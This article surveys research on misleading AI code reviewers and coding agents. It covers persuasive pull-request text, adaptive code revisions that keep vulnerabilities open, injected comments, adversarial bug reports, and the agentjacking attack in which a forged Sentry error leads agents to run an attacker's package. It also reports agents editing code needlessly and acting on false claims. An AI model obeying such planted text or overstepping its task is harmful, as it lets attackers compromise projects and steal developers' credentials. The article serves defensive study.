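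In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different text around it. The text named a senior or a junior author, described the review in reassuring or alarming terms, or reported that an earlier check had passed or failed. Every model's verdicts shifted. The description of the review had the largest effect, with an average gap between the reassuring and alarming versions of 33% of a model's normal detection rate, compared with 24% for earlier results and 18% for the author.

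The text mainly changed how readily the models flagged code and had little effect on how well they told vulnerable code from safe code. Reassuring text reduced correct detections and false alarms by almost equal amounts. But the models were already poor at this test. Half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and only about half of the functions the models flagged were vulnerable, the same proportion as random flagging would produce. The models also had to explain each verdict in ten words or fewer. A reviewer that explores a whole repository and reasons at length has more evidence to check a false explanation against.

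Shahriar and colleagues also simulated a review pipeline in which an attacker forged the author's identity, added a reassuring description and listed invented test results. Llama 3.3 then missed 97% of the vulnerabilities it had correctly detected without this text, compared with 33% for GPT-5.2 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The surrounding text generally had more effect on the detection of vulnerabilities that require reasoning, such as a program using memory it has already released, than on those with an obvious pattern.

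The experiment in which GPT-4o-mini stopped flagging almost every vulnerable file was part of a similar study by Alexopoulos and colleagues. They tried five wordings in 14,910 queries, from a firm statement that the code was vulnerable to a firm statement that it was safe. A mild suggestion that the code was safe cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's detection rate from 68.4% to 14.6%. Four of the other five models lost less than two percentage points from the mild suggestion, but most of those four lost far more from the firm statement of safety.

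In that study, the models often flagged vulnerable files for the wrong reasons. Even with neutral wording, 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's explanations for correctly flagged files described an unrelated problem, and the share was higher for the other models. Some of the detections that the models lost when given reassuring text were therefore lucky guesses.

### Thirty-three repaired vulnerabilities put back

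Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested two real review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They chose 33 known vulnerabilities that 20 open-source projects had already fixed, and prepared pull requests that undid the fixes. This attack takes little effort, because the vulnerable code already exists and a working exploit may too. The defender also has an advantage, because the repository's history contains the fix that the change would undo. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the pull requests, using each project's own review prompt, and CodeRabbit reviewed the other 16. All the tests took place on private copies.

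When the pull requests had a neutral description, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. The one that Claude Code accepted affected only a set-up that the project advises against. CodeRabbit accepted three because of a bug in its review pipeline. When the researchers simulated a fix, it rejected all three in each of five repeats. They reported the bug to the company and have withheld the details.

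Stock claims about the code did not help the attacker. In 264 tests, the researchers added statements that an expert had written the code or that it was correct, as well as misleading accounts of what it did. Only one test turned a rejection into an approval, and CodeRabbit rejected that pull request all five times the test was repeated. Such claims could also backfire. In one review, Claude Code wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

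An adaptive attacker did far better. The researchers had a language model write the description, commit message and code comments, and submitted the result for review. If the tool rejected it, the model read the review and rewrote its arguments to answer the objections, without changing the executable code. The tools approved 15 of the 33 pull requests on the first draft and 32 after up to ten revisions. Claude Code approved all 17 of its pull requests after at most four revisions, and CodeRabbit approved 15 of 16. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average.

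The figure of 32 includes the four pull requests that the tools had already accepted with a neutral description. The attack therefore overturned 28 of the 29 rejections.

The attacking model wrote what looked like a mathematical proof that a change to strapi, the open-source project whose review workflow appeared earlier, could not expose private data. The proof assumed that the protection removed by the change was still in place. Claude Code rated the change's security 10 out of 10. In another case, the attacker exploited the fact that CodeRabbit lists the searches it has used to check the code. The attacker added a comment containing the text that one search was looking for. The search then matched the comment, and CodeRabbit dropped a correct finding although the program was as vulnerable as before.

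The only attack that failed involved a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged this function in every round, whatever the description argued.

The approvals were fairly stable. When the researchers submitted each approved pull request five more times, Claude Code approved it again in 76% of reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%. When they resubmitted the rejected neutral versions, the tools approved them in only 4% and 8% of reviews, respectively. The feedback also mattered. In the 17 cases where the first draft failed but a revision succeeded, the researchers tried ten fresh drafts written without feedback. At least one of the ten was approved in only seven of these cases.

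An attacker can rehearse like this because the tools are easy to obtain. A public project's workflow file shows the prompt the project gives Claude Code, and anyone can open a CodeRabbit account. The attacker then submits only the final version to the real project.

The figure of 32 out of 33 may not apply to every tool. The researchers did not let Claude Code run the code under review, so it could not test the attacker's claims. In the Claude Code tests, the attacker used the same model as the reviewer, so its arguments may have been unusually well suited to that reviewer. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers expect that people would have found some of the descriptions suspicious.

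### Fixed comments and adaptive ones

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) reported a much more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one vulnerability each and prepared versions of each that differed only in their comments. Some had no comments, some had accurate ones, and some had comments falsely claiming that a security team had approved the code or that another system made it safe. Eight models reviewed the programs in 9,366 evaluations.

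The comments designed to suppress findings had no statistically significant effect on any model. Detection rates changed by between -4 and +5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 95% to 94%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the weakest model, found 53% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 58% with the deceptive ones. More elaborate deceptions were no more effective, though Thornton tried them on only 30 of the programs, which were easier than the rest.

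The scoring method may have missed some cases where a model was led to dismiss a vulnerability. An answer counted as a detection if it contained one of the keywords for that vulnerability, so an answer that mentioned the problem only to dismiss it could also have counted. Thornton checked 74 answers and found little sign of models merely repeating the comments, but only 14 of those answers came from the elaborate deceptions.

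Deceptive comments can make a tool miss individual vulnerabilities even if their average effect is small. With the ordinary review prompt, they caused 14 misses across 11 programs, and the comments in one program misled three models. An attacker needs only one vulnerability to go undetected and can choose one that the tool misses. Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not test an attacker who revised them.

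In *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), an attacking model wrote a new function containing a null-pointer flaw, in which a program uses a memory address that may be empty and often crashes as a result. The model then added comments that gave false reasons why the flaw could not occur. After each rejection, it read the detector's explanation and revised the comments. The attack beat four detectors in more than 90% of 125 cases, and one of them in every case. Comments that imitated the results of outside testing tools were among the most effective, because the detector could not verify them.

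These four detectors were built on models that were small or old by 2026. Two used models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the others used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work against a current commercial reviewer.

### Repairs that leave the vulnerability open

An attacker can revise the code as well as the text. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a contributor who fixes whatever problem the reviewer reports but keeps the vulnerability usable another way. In one case, the reviewer objected that a check on file locations was too loose. The attacker tightened the check, and the reviewer approved the change after testing the fix. Outsiders could still access private files by a different route.

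A partial repair persuades a reviewer in much the same way as a reassuring description, even if nobody makes a false statement. The reviewer sees that a real problem is gone and takes this as evidence that the code is now safe.

The researchers assembled 159 known vulnerabilities from 132 repositories, each with a working exploit. The reviewers were Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and both could run the code. The attacker had at most five reviews per case. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the change and an exploit still worked on the approved code. The table also gives results for three attacks that changed only text, including the methods of Alexopoulos and colleagues and Wu and Nita-Rotaru.

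| What the attacker used | Successes against Sonnet 5 | Successes against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, revised after each review | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Five ready-made descriptions, tried once each | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Title and description, revised after each review | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Code, revised after each review | 33 (20.8%) | 25 (15.7%) |
| Code, title, description and replies to the reviewer | 70 (44.0%) | Not tested |

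Revising the code succeeded far more often than any attack on the text alone. Combining code changes with both a revised description and replies was even more effective, because the attacker could partly repair the code and then explain away what remained. Adding only the description or only the replies made no statistically significant difference compared with revising the code alone.

Ten of the 33 successes against Sonnet 5 came in the first review, before the attacker received any feedback. The reviewer missed those vulnerabilities with little influence from the attacker, so they are closer to ordinary errors than to suppressed findings. Detailed feedback helped the attacker achieve the rest. The total fell from 33 to 19 when the attacker learned only whether the reviewer had approved the change, and to 25 when it also learned the location of the problem.

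The attacker in this study knew the vulnerability, had a working exploit and could check that each revision was still vulnerable before submitting it. A malicious contributor who reintroduces a known flaw could have the same advantages. Attacking Sonnet 5 in all 159 cases cost only $421, or less than $3 per case.

### Why the results differ

Attacks on the same kind of tool had rates of about 1% and 97%, and much of the gap comes from how often the attacker could try again. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that stock claims failed against two tools, but the same tools later approved almost every revised version. Thornton didn't revise the comments, so the small effect in that study is consistent with the failure of the stock claims and doesn't show that revised comments would fail.

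The number of attempts varied widely even among adaptive attacks. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried comments in ten styles and revised each up to five times, for up to 60 attempts per vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues allowed eleven reviews, and Gong and colleagues allowed five. Revised comments might therefore have achieved more than 1.3% in the newest study if it had allowed the original number of attempts.

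The strength of the reviewer probably matters too. The method that got all 17 pull requests past Claude Code running early 2026 models succeeded in only 13 of 159 cases against Sonnet 5. But the newer reviewer could also run code and was instructed to inspect every changed part independently, and the attacker could change only the title and description, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the model. In Thornton's tests, weaker models found fewer vulnerabilities but were no easier to mislead, so a stronger model is not necessarily harder to mislead.

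The channel that carries the misleading text also matters. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed only the pull request's description, Claude Code rejected 12 of the 17 attacks it had approved, but CodeRabbit rejected only 4 of 15. The commit messages and comments were often enough to mislead CodeRabbit. A test that covers only one of these channels can therefore miss a weakness in another.

The test material explains much of the rest. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and a static analyser could detect the vulnerability in every one. In such a program, the evidence against a false comment is easy to see. In a real project, whether a change is safe may depend on several other files, so a false explanation is harder to disprove.

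The results from Gong and colleagues are the most relevant for a team that uses a current, capable review tool. They suggest that text alone rarely misleads the tool within five attempts, but that an attacker who can also revise the code succeeds too often for the tool's approval to count as proof of safety.

### Harmful code in very large files

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) begins with a real attempt to mislead an automated reviewer. Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network and uses language models to look for abuse. In March 2026, while investigating a surge in scripts that routed users' internet traffic through Cloudflare, its security team found a script with thousands of lines of comments in several languages under the heading "Notice to AI". The comments were meant to make the reviewer classify the script as harmless.

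The company then took 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive, added similar comments in varying amounts, and tested seven models in 18,400 calls. The most easily misled model detected 90% of the scripts without the comments but only 67% with as few as 20 added. Adding 1,000 or more comments often made the models more likely to flag a script, because they treated so many claims of safety as a sign of fraud.

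Cloudflare concludes that the comments work best when they take up less than 1% of a file. In that range, the models detected 53% of the scripts, compared with 67% when there were no added comments. When comments made up more than a quarter of the file, the models detected 99%. But the same number of comments takes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did badly on large files anyway. The low detection rate may therefore be due more to file size than to the comments.

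Size had a much greater effect. The models detected nearly all malicious scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those larger than 3 megabytes. The large scripts typically contained whole libraries of ordinary code with a small harmful part inside.

A model may miss that part because it never receives it. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. In these tests the limits ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes, so no model could read a script of more than 3 megabytes in full, and Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts to make them fit. Some of the fall in detection must therefore come from code that the models never received. Cloudflare reports that models also missed harmful code that did fit, because so much harmless code surrounded it.

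An attacker benefits in both cases, but a project can do more about the first. A tool can report which files it shortened or skipped, so that people know part of the change has not been reviewed. A project can also reject pull requests that include a bundled copy of a library, and download the library from its official source instead.

Very large numbers of comments also caused some of the strongest models to stop giving their answers in the required format or to refuse to answer at all. If a pipeline treats a missing answer as approval, an attacker can get a change approved this way without persuading the model that the code is safe. It is safer to block the change until the tool or a person has reviewed it.

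Cloudflare does not name the models, so a buyer cannot look up the results for a particular product. The study examines malicious scripts, and detecting those is a different task from finding vulnerabilities in legitimate code, although the limits on what a model can read apply to both.

### Defects in familiar-looking code

Language models are trained on countless programs containing common routines, such as sorting a list or finding a prime number. When a model recognises one of these routines, it may treat the code as the usual version and miss a small change. For example, a function that checks whether a letter is a vowel might leave out "u", and the model would still analyse the code as if the function accepted "u". An attacker can use such an error to make a model treat a broken safety check as working, or a harmful section of code as never running.

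*Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by asking models to predict the output of programs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right about 89% of the time on the original Python programs. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers added a correct version of a familiar routine, but dropped to 17% when the routine contained a small defect. A detailed warning about the trick made no difference overall, and giving the functions and variables meaningless names helped only a little.

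Newer models that reason at length before answering caught most of these defects, but one altered routine reduced their accuracy from 100% to 13%. The researchers ran only a few such tests, and they measured how well the models predicted a program's output, so the figures don't show how often a review tool would miss a vulnerability. Running the code with the right input would reveal the defect, so a reviewer that can run code is better protected than one that only reads it.

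### Defences that protect the verdict

The most direct defence against persuasion is to remove the text that an attacker controls. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the description, commit message and comments from the approved attacks, Claude Code's approvals fell from 17 to 1 and CodeRabbit's from 15 to 3. The tools had accepted these same four cases with neutral text. For CodeRabbit, all three kinds of text had to be removed, because one attack still succeeded through the comments alone and another through the commit message alone.

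Stripping comments before analysis cannot stop an attacker who revises the code, and it also removes honest explanations. Cloudflare recommends it and calls it highly effective, but reports no separate test of it. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without comments.

That evidence of harm is weak. The 89% was DeepSeek's rate on uncommented code, and Thornton's own analysis found no statistically significant difference between it and the 93%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored higher without comments than with the deceptive ones, so a team should test the effect on its own tool before ruling the measure out.

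Tools can keep useful comments without letting them overturn a finding. Thornton ran each review twice, once with comments and once without, and kept the findings from both. This detected 96.1% of the vulnerabilities at twice the cost. A false comment can mislead the review that includes it, but it cannot remove what the other review found. Keeping every finding may also produce more false alarms, which the study did not measure. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested two other methods. In one, a separate review examined the code without comments, and the main detector had to consider its result. In the other, a filter removed only claims that the visible code could not confirm. Both helped much more than telling the detector to distrust comments.

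Such warnings have had mixed results. In Thornton's tests, a prompt that told models to treat all comments as untrusted reduced the misses caused by deceptive comments from 14 to 4. Shahriar and colleagues found that a detailed warning reduced the success rate of their combined attack against GPT-5.2 from 33% to 9%, but raised it against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 16% to 25%. A warning is easy to add, but a team can't assume that it will help with a particular model.

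A static-analysis cross-check gives the model the results of a conventional analyser, which a description cannot change, and asks it to verify them. Thornton found this the best of four defences. It detected 96.9% of the vulnerabilities and caught 27 of 57 that the models had missed. But the test favoured the method because every program contained a vulnerability that such analysers could detect, while real projects also have flaws that no analyser rule covers.

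Gong and colleagues tested several defences on the 33 cases in which revised code had fooled Sonnet 5, and let the attacker adapt again for up to five reviews. In a root-cause review, the tool checks whether the original security problem is still possible, not just whether the contributor has dealt with its last objection. The table shows how many attacks each defence stopped and what the reviews cost, compared with $12 for ordinary review of the same cases.

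| Review method | Attacks stopped, out of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Root-cause review | 23 | $52 |
| Fresh inspection of the whole change each time | 22 | $53 |
| Static analysis before approval | 20 | $50 |
| Ordinary review with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Running a known exploit before approval | 29 | $73 |

Root-cause review stopped the most attacks among the methods that need no prior knowledge of the vulnerability. The three-case difference between it and static analysis is too small to show which is better. Changing the instructions for Sonnet 5 stopped at least as many attacks as moving to the stronger model, at about half the cost.

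These results may make all the defences look more effective than they are. Gong and colleagues selected the 33 cases because ordinary review had approved them, and did not run ordinary review on them again. Verdicts vary between runs, so a second ordinary review might also have stopped some of the attacks. None of the methods rejected the developers' genuine repairs for the same 33 vulnerabilities, but the researchers did not test how often the stricter reviews would object to everyday changes.

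Root-cause review fails when the tool looks for the wrong root cause. In one case, the tool carefully checked for a different problem and approved code that an attacker could still crash. Even with a working exploit to run, the tool missed four attacks, partly because the remaining route into the program differed slightly from the one the exploit used.

A project can keep an exploit for each vulnerability it repairs, though not for vulnerabilities nobody has discovered. If the project adds these exploits to its automated tests, a pull request that undoes a repair will fail, whatever the contributor writes in the description. The contributor may also delete the test, so the project should require a person to approve any removal of a security test.

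Gong and colleagues also suggest giving contributors less feedback once a security problem appears, because detailed explanations helped the attacker. This would also make it harder for honest contributors to fix their code, and it would do little against an attacker who rehearses on a private copy, where the same product still gives full explanations.

These tools also miss some vulnerabilities when nobody is trying to deceive them. The models in Thornton's study often missed race conditions, where the outcome depends on the exact timing of events, and mistakes in complicated permission rules. Removing comments does not help the models find these flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that projects could stop using AI security reviews on pull requests from untrusted contributors, because an approval may create false confidence. A less drastic option is to use the tool's warnings but ignore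 its approvals, so that a person still decides whether to merge the change.

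## False findings and harmful fixes

A project that heeds a tool's warnings but ignores its approvals is safer only if the warnings are worth reading. Each false finding takes up a reviewer's time, and enough of them can cause the reviewer to miss a real one. If a project blocks merging until the tool reports no problems, a false finding can also delay a good change, such as an urgent security fix. Worse, a developer or coding agent may believe the finding and change sound code in a way that makes it vulnerable.

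### Alerts on repaired files

False findings are common even without an attack. In their experiment on wording, Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested six models on files in which developers had already repaired the vulnerability. The table shows how often each model raised an alert when the request contained no hint.

| Model | Alerts on vulnerable files | Alerts on repaired files |
|---|---|---|
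| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% |

Haiku flagged files with and without the vulnerability equally often, so its alerts did not help identify the vulnerable ones. When it flagged a vulnerable file, it gave the wrong reason 71% of the time, the highest share of the six models.

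Suppose a team uses Opus 4.5 to search 1,000 files for one kind of flaw, and 50 of them (5%) contain it. At the detection rate from the experiment, the model would flag about 48 of those 50. It would also flag 836 of the other 950 if it treated them as it treated the repaired files. Only 48 of the 884 flagged files, or 5.4%, would contain the flaw, barely better than picking files at random. If 46% of the explanations for those 48 were wrong, as in the experiment, only about 26 reports would describe the flaw itself.

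Better detection would hardly help, since finding all 50 vulnerable files would raise the share of correct alerts to just 5.6%. If the tool flagged only 10% of the other files, that share would rise to about a third. A vendor that advertises only its detection rate therefore omits the more important figure, the false positive rate.

Some of those 836 alerts would still be useful, because a file without the target flaw can have other bugs. The researchers checked 240 alerts on repaired files by hand and found that 181 were false and 59 identified real, unrelated bugs. Opus 4.5 did much better than average, with 57.5% of its sampled alerts identifying a real bug. At that rate, about 480 of the 836 alerts would be useful to a team that wanted to hear about any bug.

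In 40% of the false alerts, the model had missed a safety check in the code. In 39%, it had misinterpreted what the code did. For example, Opus 4.5 got the order of two operations wrong and reported a number overflow in the image program ImageMagick that could not happen.

These rates probably overstate the problem in current products. The models had to judge single files without seeing the rest of the project, and many review tools filter out weak findings.

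### Real bugs that maintainers do not fix

Newer models make fewer false claims when they can explore a project and choose what to report. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to find bugs in 20 open-source repositories as they stood in January 2025. The researchers then compared the reports with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months.

At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. But a panel of AI judges examined 100 findings from each of nine models, tried to demonstrate each bug, and confirmed about 85% of the findings. The confirmation rate was 64–73% for three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and 89–95% for the others. A human grader checked a sample and agreed with the panel in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict.

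Most of the findings were therefore correct, but maintainers had not yet dealt with the bugs or did not consider them important. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would still be unfixed after ten years at the maintainers' current pace. Of the models, Muse Spark 1.3 reported the most problems, averaging 8,372 per run, or more than 400 per repository. A reviewer would have to read all of them to find the few important ones.

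The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have described this workload in detail. In a May 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and were better than ever. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) calls this "high quality chaos" and says it began around March.

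In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl reports of 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. The low total is partly because the project had recently narrowed its definition of a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks the service labels bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

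An exaggerated severity rating does some of the same damage as a false finding, because it puts a minor bug ahead of more urgent work. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's Mythos model had earlier flagged five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers accepted one. Three of the five were issues that curl's documentation already described.

### Harmful fixes without an attacker

One of the 45 reports in curl's November batch was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A maintainer who knew the code caught the error, but an agent told to apply every suggested fix would have applied this one too.

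*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation very close to a coding agent receiving a false finding. The agents received 200 bug reports about problems that developers had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the program alone. They changed it anyway in 35–65% of cases, depending on the model, and some did so even after noticing that the problem was gone.

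Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first did not help unless it was also told that it could stop if there was nothing to fix. With that addition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. However, the same instruction made both models more likely to wrongly leave the code alone when an earlier fix was incomplete. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 93.6% of those cases, compared with 77.3% without the instruction.

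*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) examined code changes that agents had made beyond what a repair required, and found that 89% altered the program's behaviour. Some made the program hide an error that it had previously reported. The tests that the agents added caught 73.2% of artificial bugs planted in the necessary changes but only 31.2% of those planted in the unnecessary ones. An unnecessary change may be harmless, and the study did not measure how many did harm.

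An agent can also create a vulnerability by acting on its own false claims. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traced 127 of 188 failed patches to at least one false claim the agent made about the code, the task or the fix. In one case, the agent guessed what a requirement meant and wrote a patch that let users bypass a permission check.

### Bug reports that steer a repair agent

If a project lets an agent repair the bugs that users report, an attacker can try to get a harmful fix by writing a bug report, without making an analysis tool produce a false finding.

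Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, tested misleading bug reports on private copies of five well-known Python projects. They used a small language model to write 51 reports and gave them to SWE-agent, a repair agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

Fourteen reports were complaints about genuine security fixes. One was a request to remove a check that a recent fix had added to Django, a framework for building websites, on the grounds that it was rejecting legitimate web pages. The agent undid the security fix in 13 of the 14 cases. Other reports led it to add insecure code or tests that could leak secrets from the build pipeline. Thirteen reports were intended only to waste computing time and reviewers' attention, and all of them worked.

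The project's own tests failed outright on only 12 of the 51 patches, and GitHub's static analyser CodeQL flagged none. Copilot's code review raised some security concern about 30, but it displayed only one of these as a high-confidence comment. The best filter for incoming reports stopped 24. Together, that filter and Copilot's review caught 35, provided somebody read and acted on Copilot's minor comments.

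The attacker also has a cost advantage. A misleading report cost about $0.0003 to write, while the agent's work on it cost an average of $0.87, roughly 3,000 times as much.

In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reports that were harder to recognise as malicious. Each described a real bug and added a plausible request for extra code, which contained a vulnerability. On average across three models, the agent fixed the bug, passed the tests and added the vulnerability in 51.7% of 750 attempts. A reviewer would therefore see a patch that solved the reported problem. The strongest detector they tried examined the report, the patch and static analysis results together, and classified 75.8% of cases correctly.

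The success rate is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only reports that had already fooled another model. Many of the planted vulnerabilities also required the attacker to control a setting on the machine running the program, which an outsider usually cannot do. Undoing an old security fix is a more practical attack.

Trad and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 only on the 206 attacks that had fooled all three other models. Opus added the malicious code and passed the tests in 85.4% of these cases. The researchers suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions so well, but their test cannot show this because it left out the attacks that other models had resisted.

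### Agentjacking

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which specialises in protecting AI agents, announced an attack it called agentjacking. The attack used a forged error report in Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from running websites and apps. No code scanner produced a false finding, and nobody changed the source code.

Sentry accepts error reports from anyone who has a project's public key, which developers normally place in their website's code. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes how an attacker could use that key to send a false error containing formatted text. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that the text included a "Resolution" section made to look like Sentry's own advice.

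When a developer asked a coding agent to fix a project's unresolved errors, the agent fetched a false error report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command in the report's "Resolution" section. According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the command installed and ran a package that an attacker controlled, with all the developer's permissions. The package could steal access keys without changing the project's code.

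Tenet reported an 85% success rate across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when it had told them to ignore untrusted data. It also found 2,388 organisations whose public keys would have let an attacker send false errors. The attack works only if an organisation has connected a coding agent to Sentry, and the figure does not show how many had done so.

Accounts of the test differ. Tenet Security wrote that more than 100 agents acted on the false errors "in controlled testing", while SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* said that assistants in more than 100 companies did. Tenet confirmed that its code ran at some real organisations, so the attack worked outside a laboratory, although Tenet carried it out itself.

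According to The Next Web, Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific piece of text. An attacker could presumably get past that filter by changing the wording. Sentry has a point, however, because error reports naturally contain outside text, and the agent turns that text into a command.

### Deliberate false findings in real projects

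There is little public evidence that attackers have deliberately made AI code analysis tools report false problems in real projects. The misleading bug reports came from researchers working on copies of projects, and the Sentry errors came from a security company. Of the 43 hidden instructions that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, eight were meant to change an agent's decision, but none is known to have succeeded.

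People have invented security problems for money. When curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026, its notice said that the rewards encouraged people to "make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Stenberg had tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI and banning those who used it, but reporters stopped admitting it or opened new accounts, according to LWN. These people sent false reports directly to maintainers rather than manipulating a tool that the project trusted.

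Attackers may have little reason to induce false findings just by telling a model that code is vulnerable. When Alexopoulos and colleagues told the models that a repaired file was vulnerable, most raised hardly any more alerts because they were already flagging nearly everything. An attacker gains more by controlling the suggested fix. Hidden text can alter the code an assistant such as GitLab Duo suggests, and in the intrusion Mandiant reported, a hijacked assistant recommended a poisoned package.

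### When repair and merging are automatic

If a person reads a false finding and rejects it, the project loses only the time spent reading it. If an agent writes a patch first, the reviewer has to judge a finished change that comes with a convincing explanation and usually passes the tests. If the project also merges patches automatically, a harmful change can be accepted without anyone reviewing it. In the experiment by Przymus and colleagues, 24 of the 38 patches intended to harm security caused no new test failures and no CodeQL warning, so a project that relied on those two checks alone would have merged all 24.

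Products already offer parts of such a process. A project that used Copilot's hand-off to a coding agent and also turned on its optional ability to approve changes could merge a change based on a false finding without anyone checking it.

Requiring the agent to demonstrate the problem before changing anything would prevent many ordinary mistakes. It would not reliably stop the agent from acting on the complaint about Django, because a security check may really reject some unusual but legitimate pages. The agent could then demonstrate the problem and still make a dangerous fix. A person should therefore approve any change that removes or loosens a security check, even if the bug report is accurate.

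Projects can also limit automatic repair to reports from trusted people and services, which would keep out misleading reports from strangers. That rule would not have prevented agentjacking, because the developers trusted Sentry, which passed on a stranger's text.

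## Limiting what a steered tool can do

A tool that reviews strangers' pull requests has to read text that may contain instructions meant for the model, and no filter reliably removes all of them. In October 2025, a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks, as Willison (2025) recounts in *New prompt injection papers*. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and the 500 people in a prize competition beat all of them.

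Newer models resist injections better, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Wiz's advice to assume that injections will work and to limit the tool's access therefore still holds. GitHub made the same assumption when it designed Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents in build pipelines. According to *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub's engineers expect an agent to try to read and change things it shouldn't, and to misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

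### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison advises users to avoid combining them. Some vendors say their filters catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers that a failing grade in security because attackers look for the other 5%.

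Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Changing state includes deleting a file or merging code, so the rule also covers sabotage without data theft.

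A tool that reviews strangers' pull requests reads untrusted input and communicates externally when it posts a review, so under Meta's rule it must not have access to private data or sensitive systems. This is feasible on a public repository, because the code is already public and the project can keep its secrets elsewhere.

The rule is too strict for some private projects if taken literally. A company's reviewer may read private code, open a dependency that a stranger wrote, and post a comment, which gives it all three properties. But no data has leaked if the comment is visible only to colleagues who can already read the code. Meta allows for this in its example of an email assistant that can write only to trusted recipients. A reviewer that can also load any web page is more dangerous, because its requests can carry private code to an outside site.

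In other cases the rule is too loose. Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected in an online discussion that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. He later noted in an update that Meta had changed the label to "lower risk". For example, a code review tool that can approve pull requests could let a vulnerability into the project without access to any secrets.

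Attackers can also work across sessions. The attacker who hijacked Cline's issue bot did this to reach a more privileged job. A project that checks each job against the rule separately could miss this route, so it has to treat the output of any exposed job as untrusted input for the next one.

### Controls on triggers, tokens and secrets

Restricting who can start a run keeps many strangers' instructions from reaching the model. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let administrators decide centrally which people and events may start a workflow. Previously, an attacker with access to a repository could alter the workflow file in a commit, and GitHub would run the altered version. GitHub now checks the central rules before a run begins. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) suggested that organisations could use such rules to forbid pull_request_target, the trigger that gives jobs access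 to secrets even when a stranger proposed the change.

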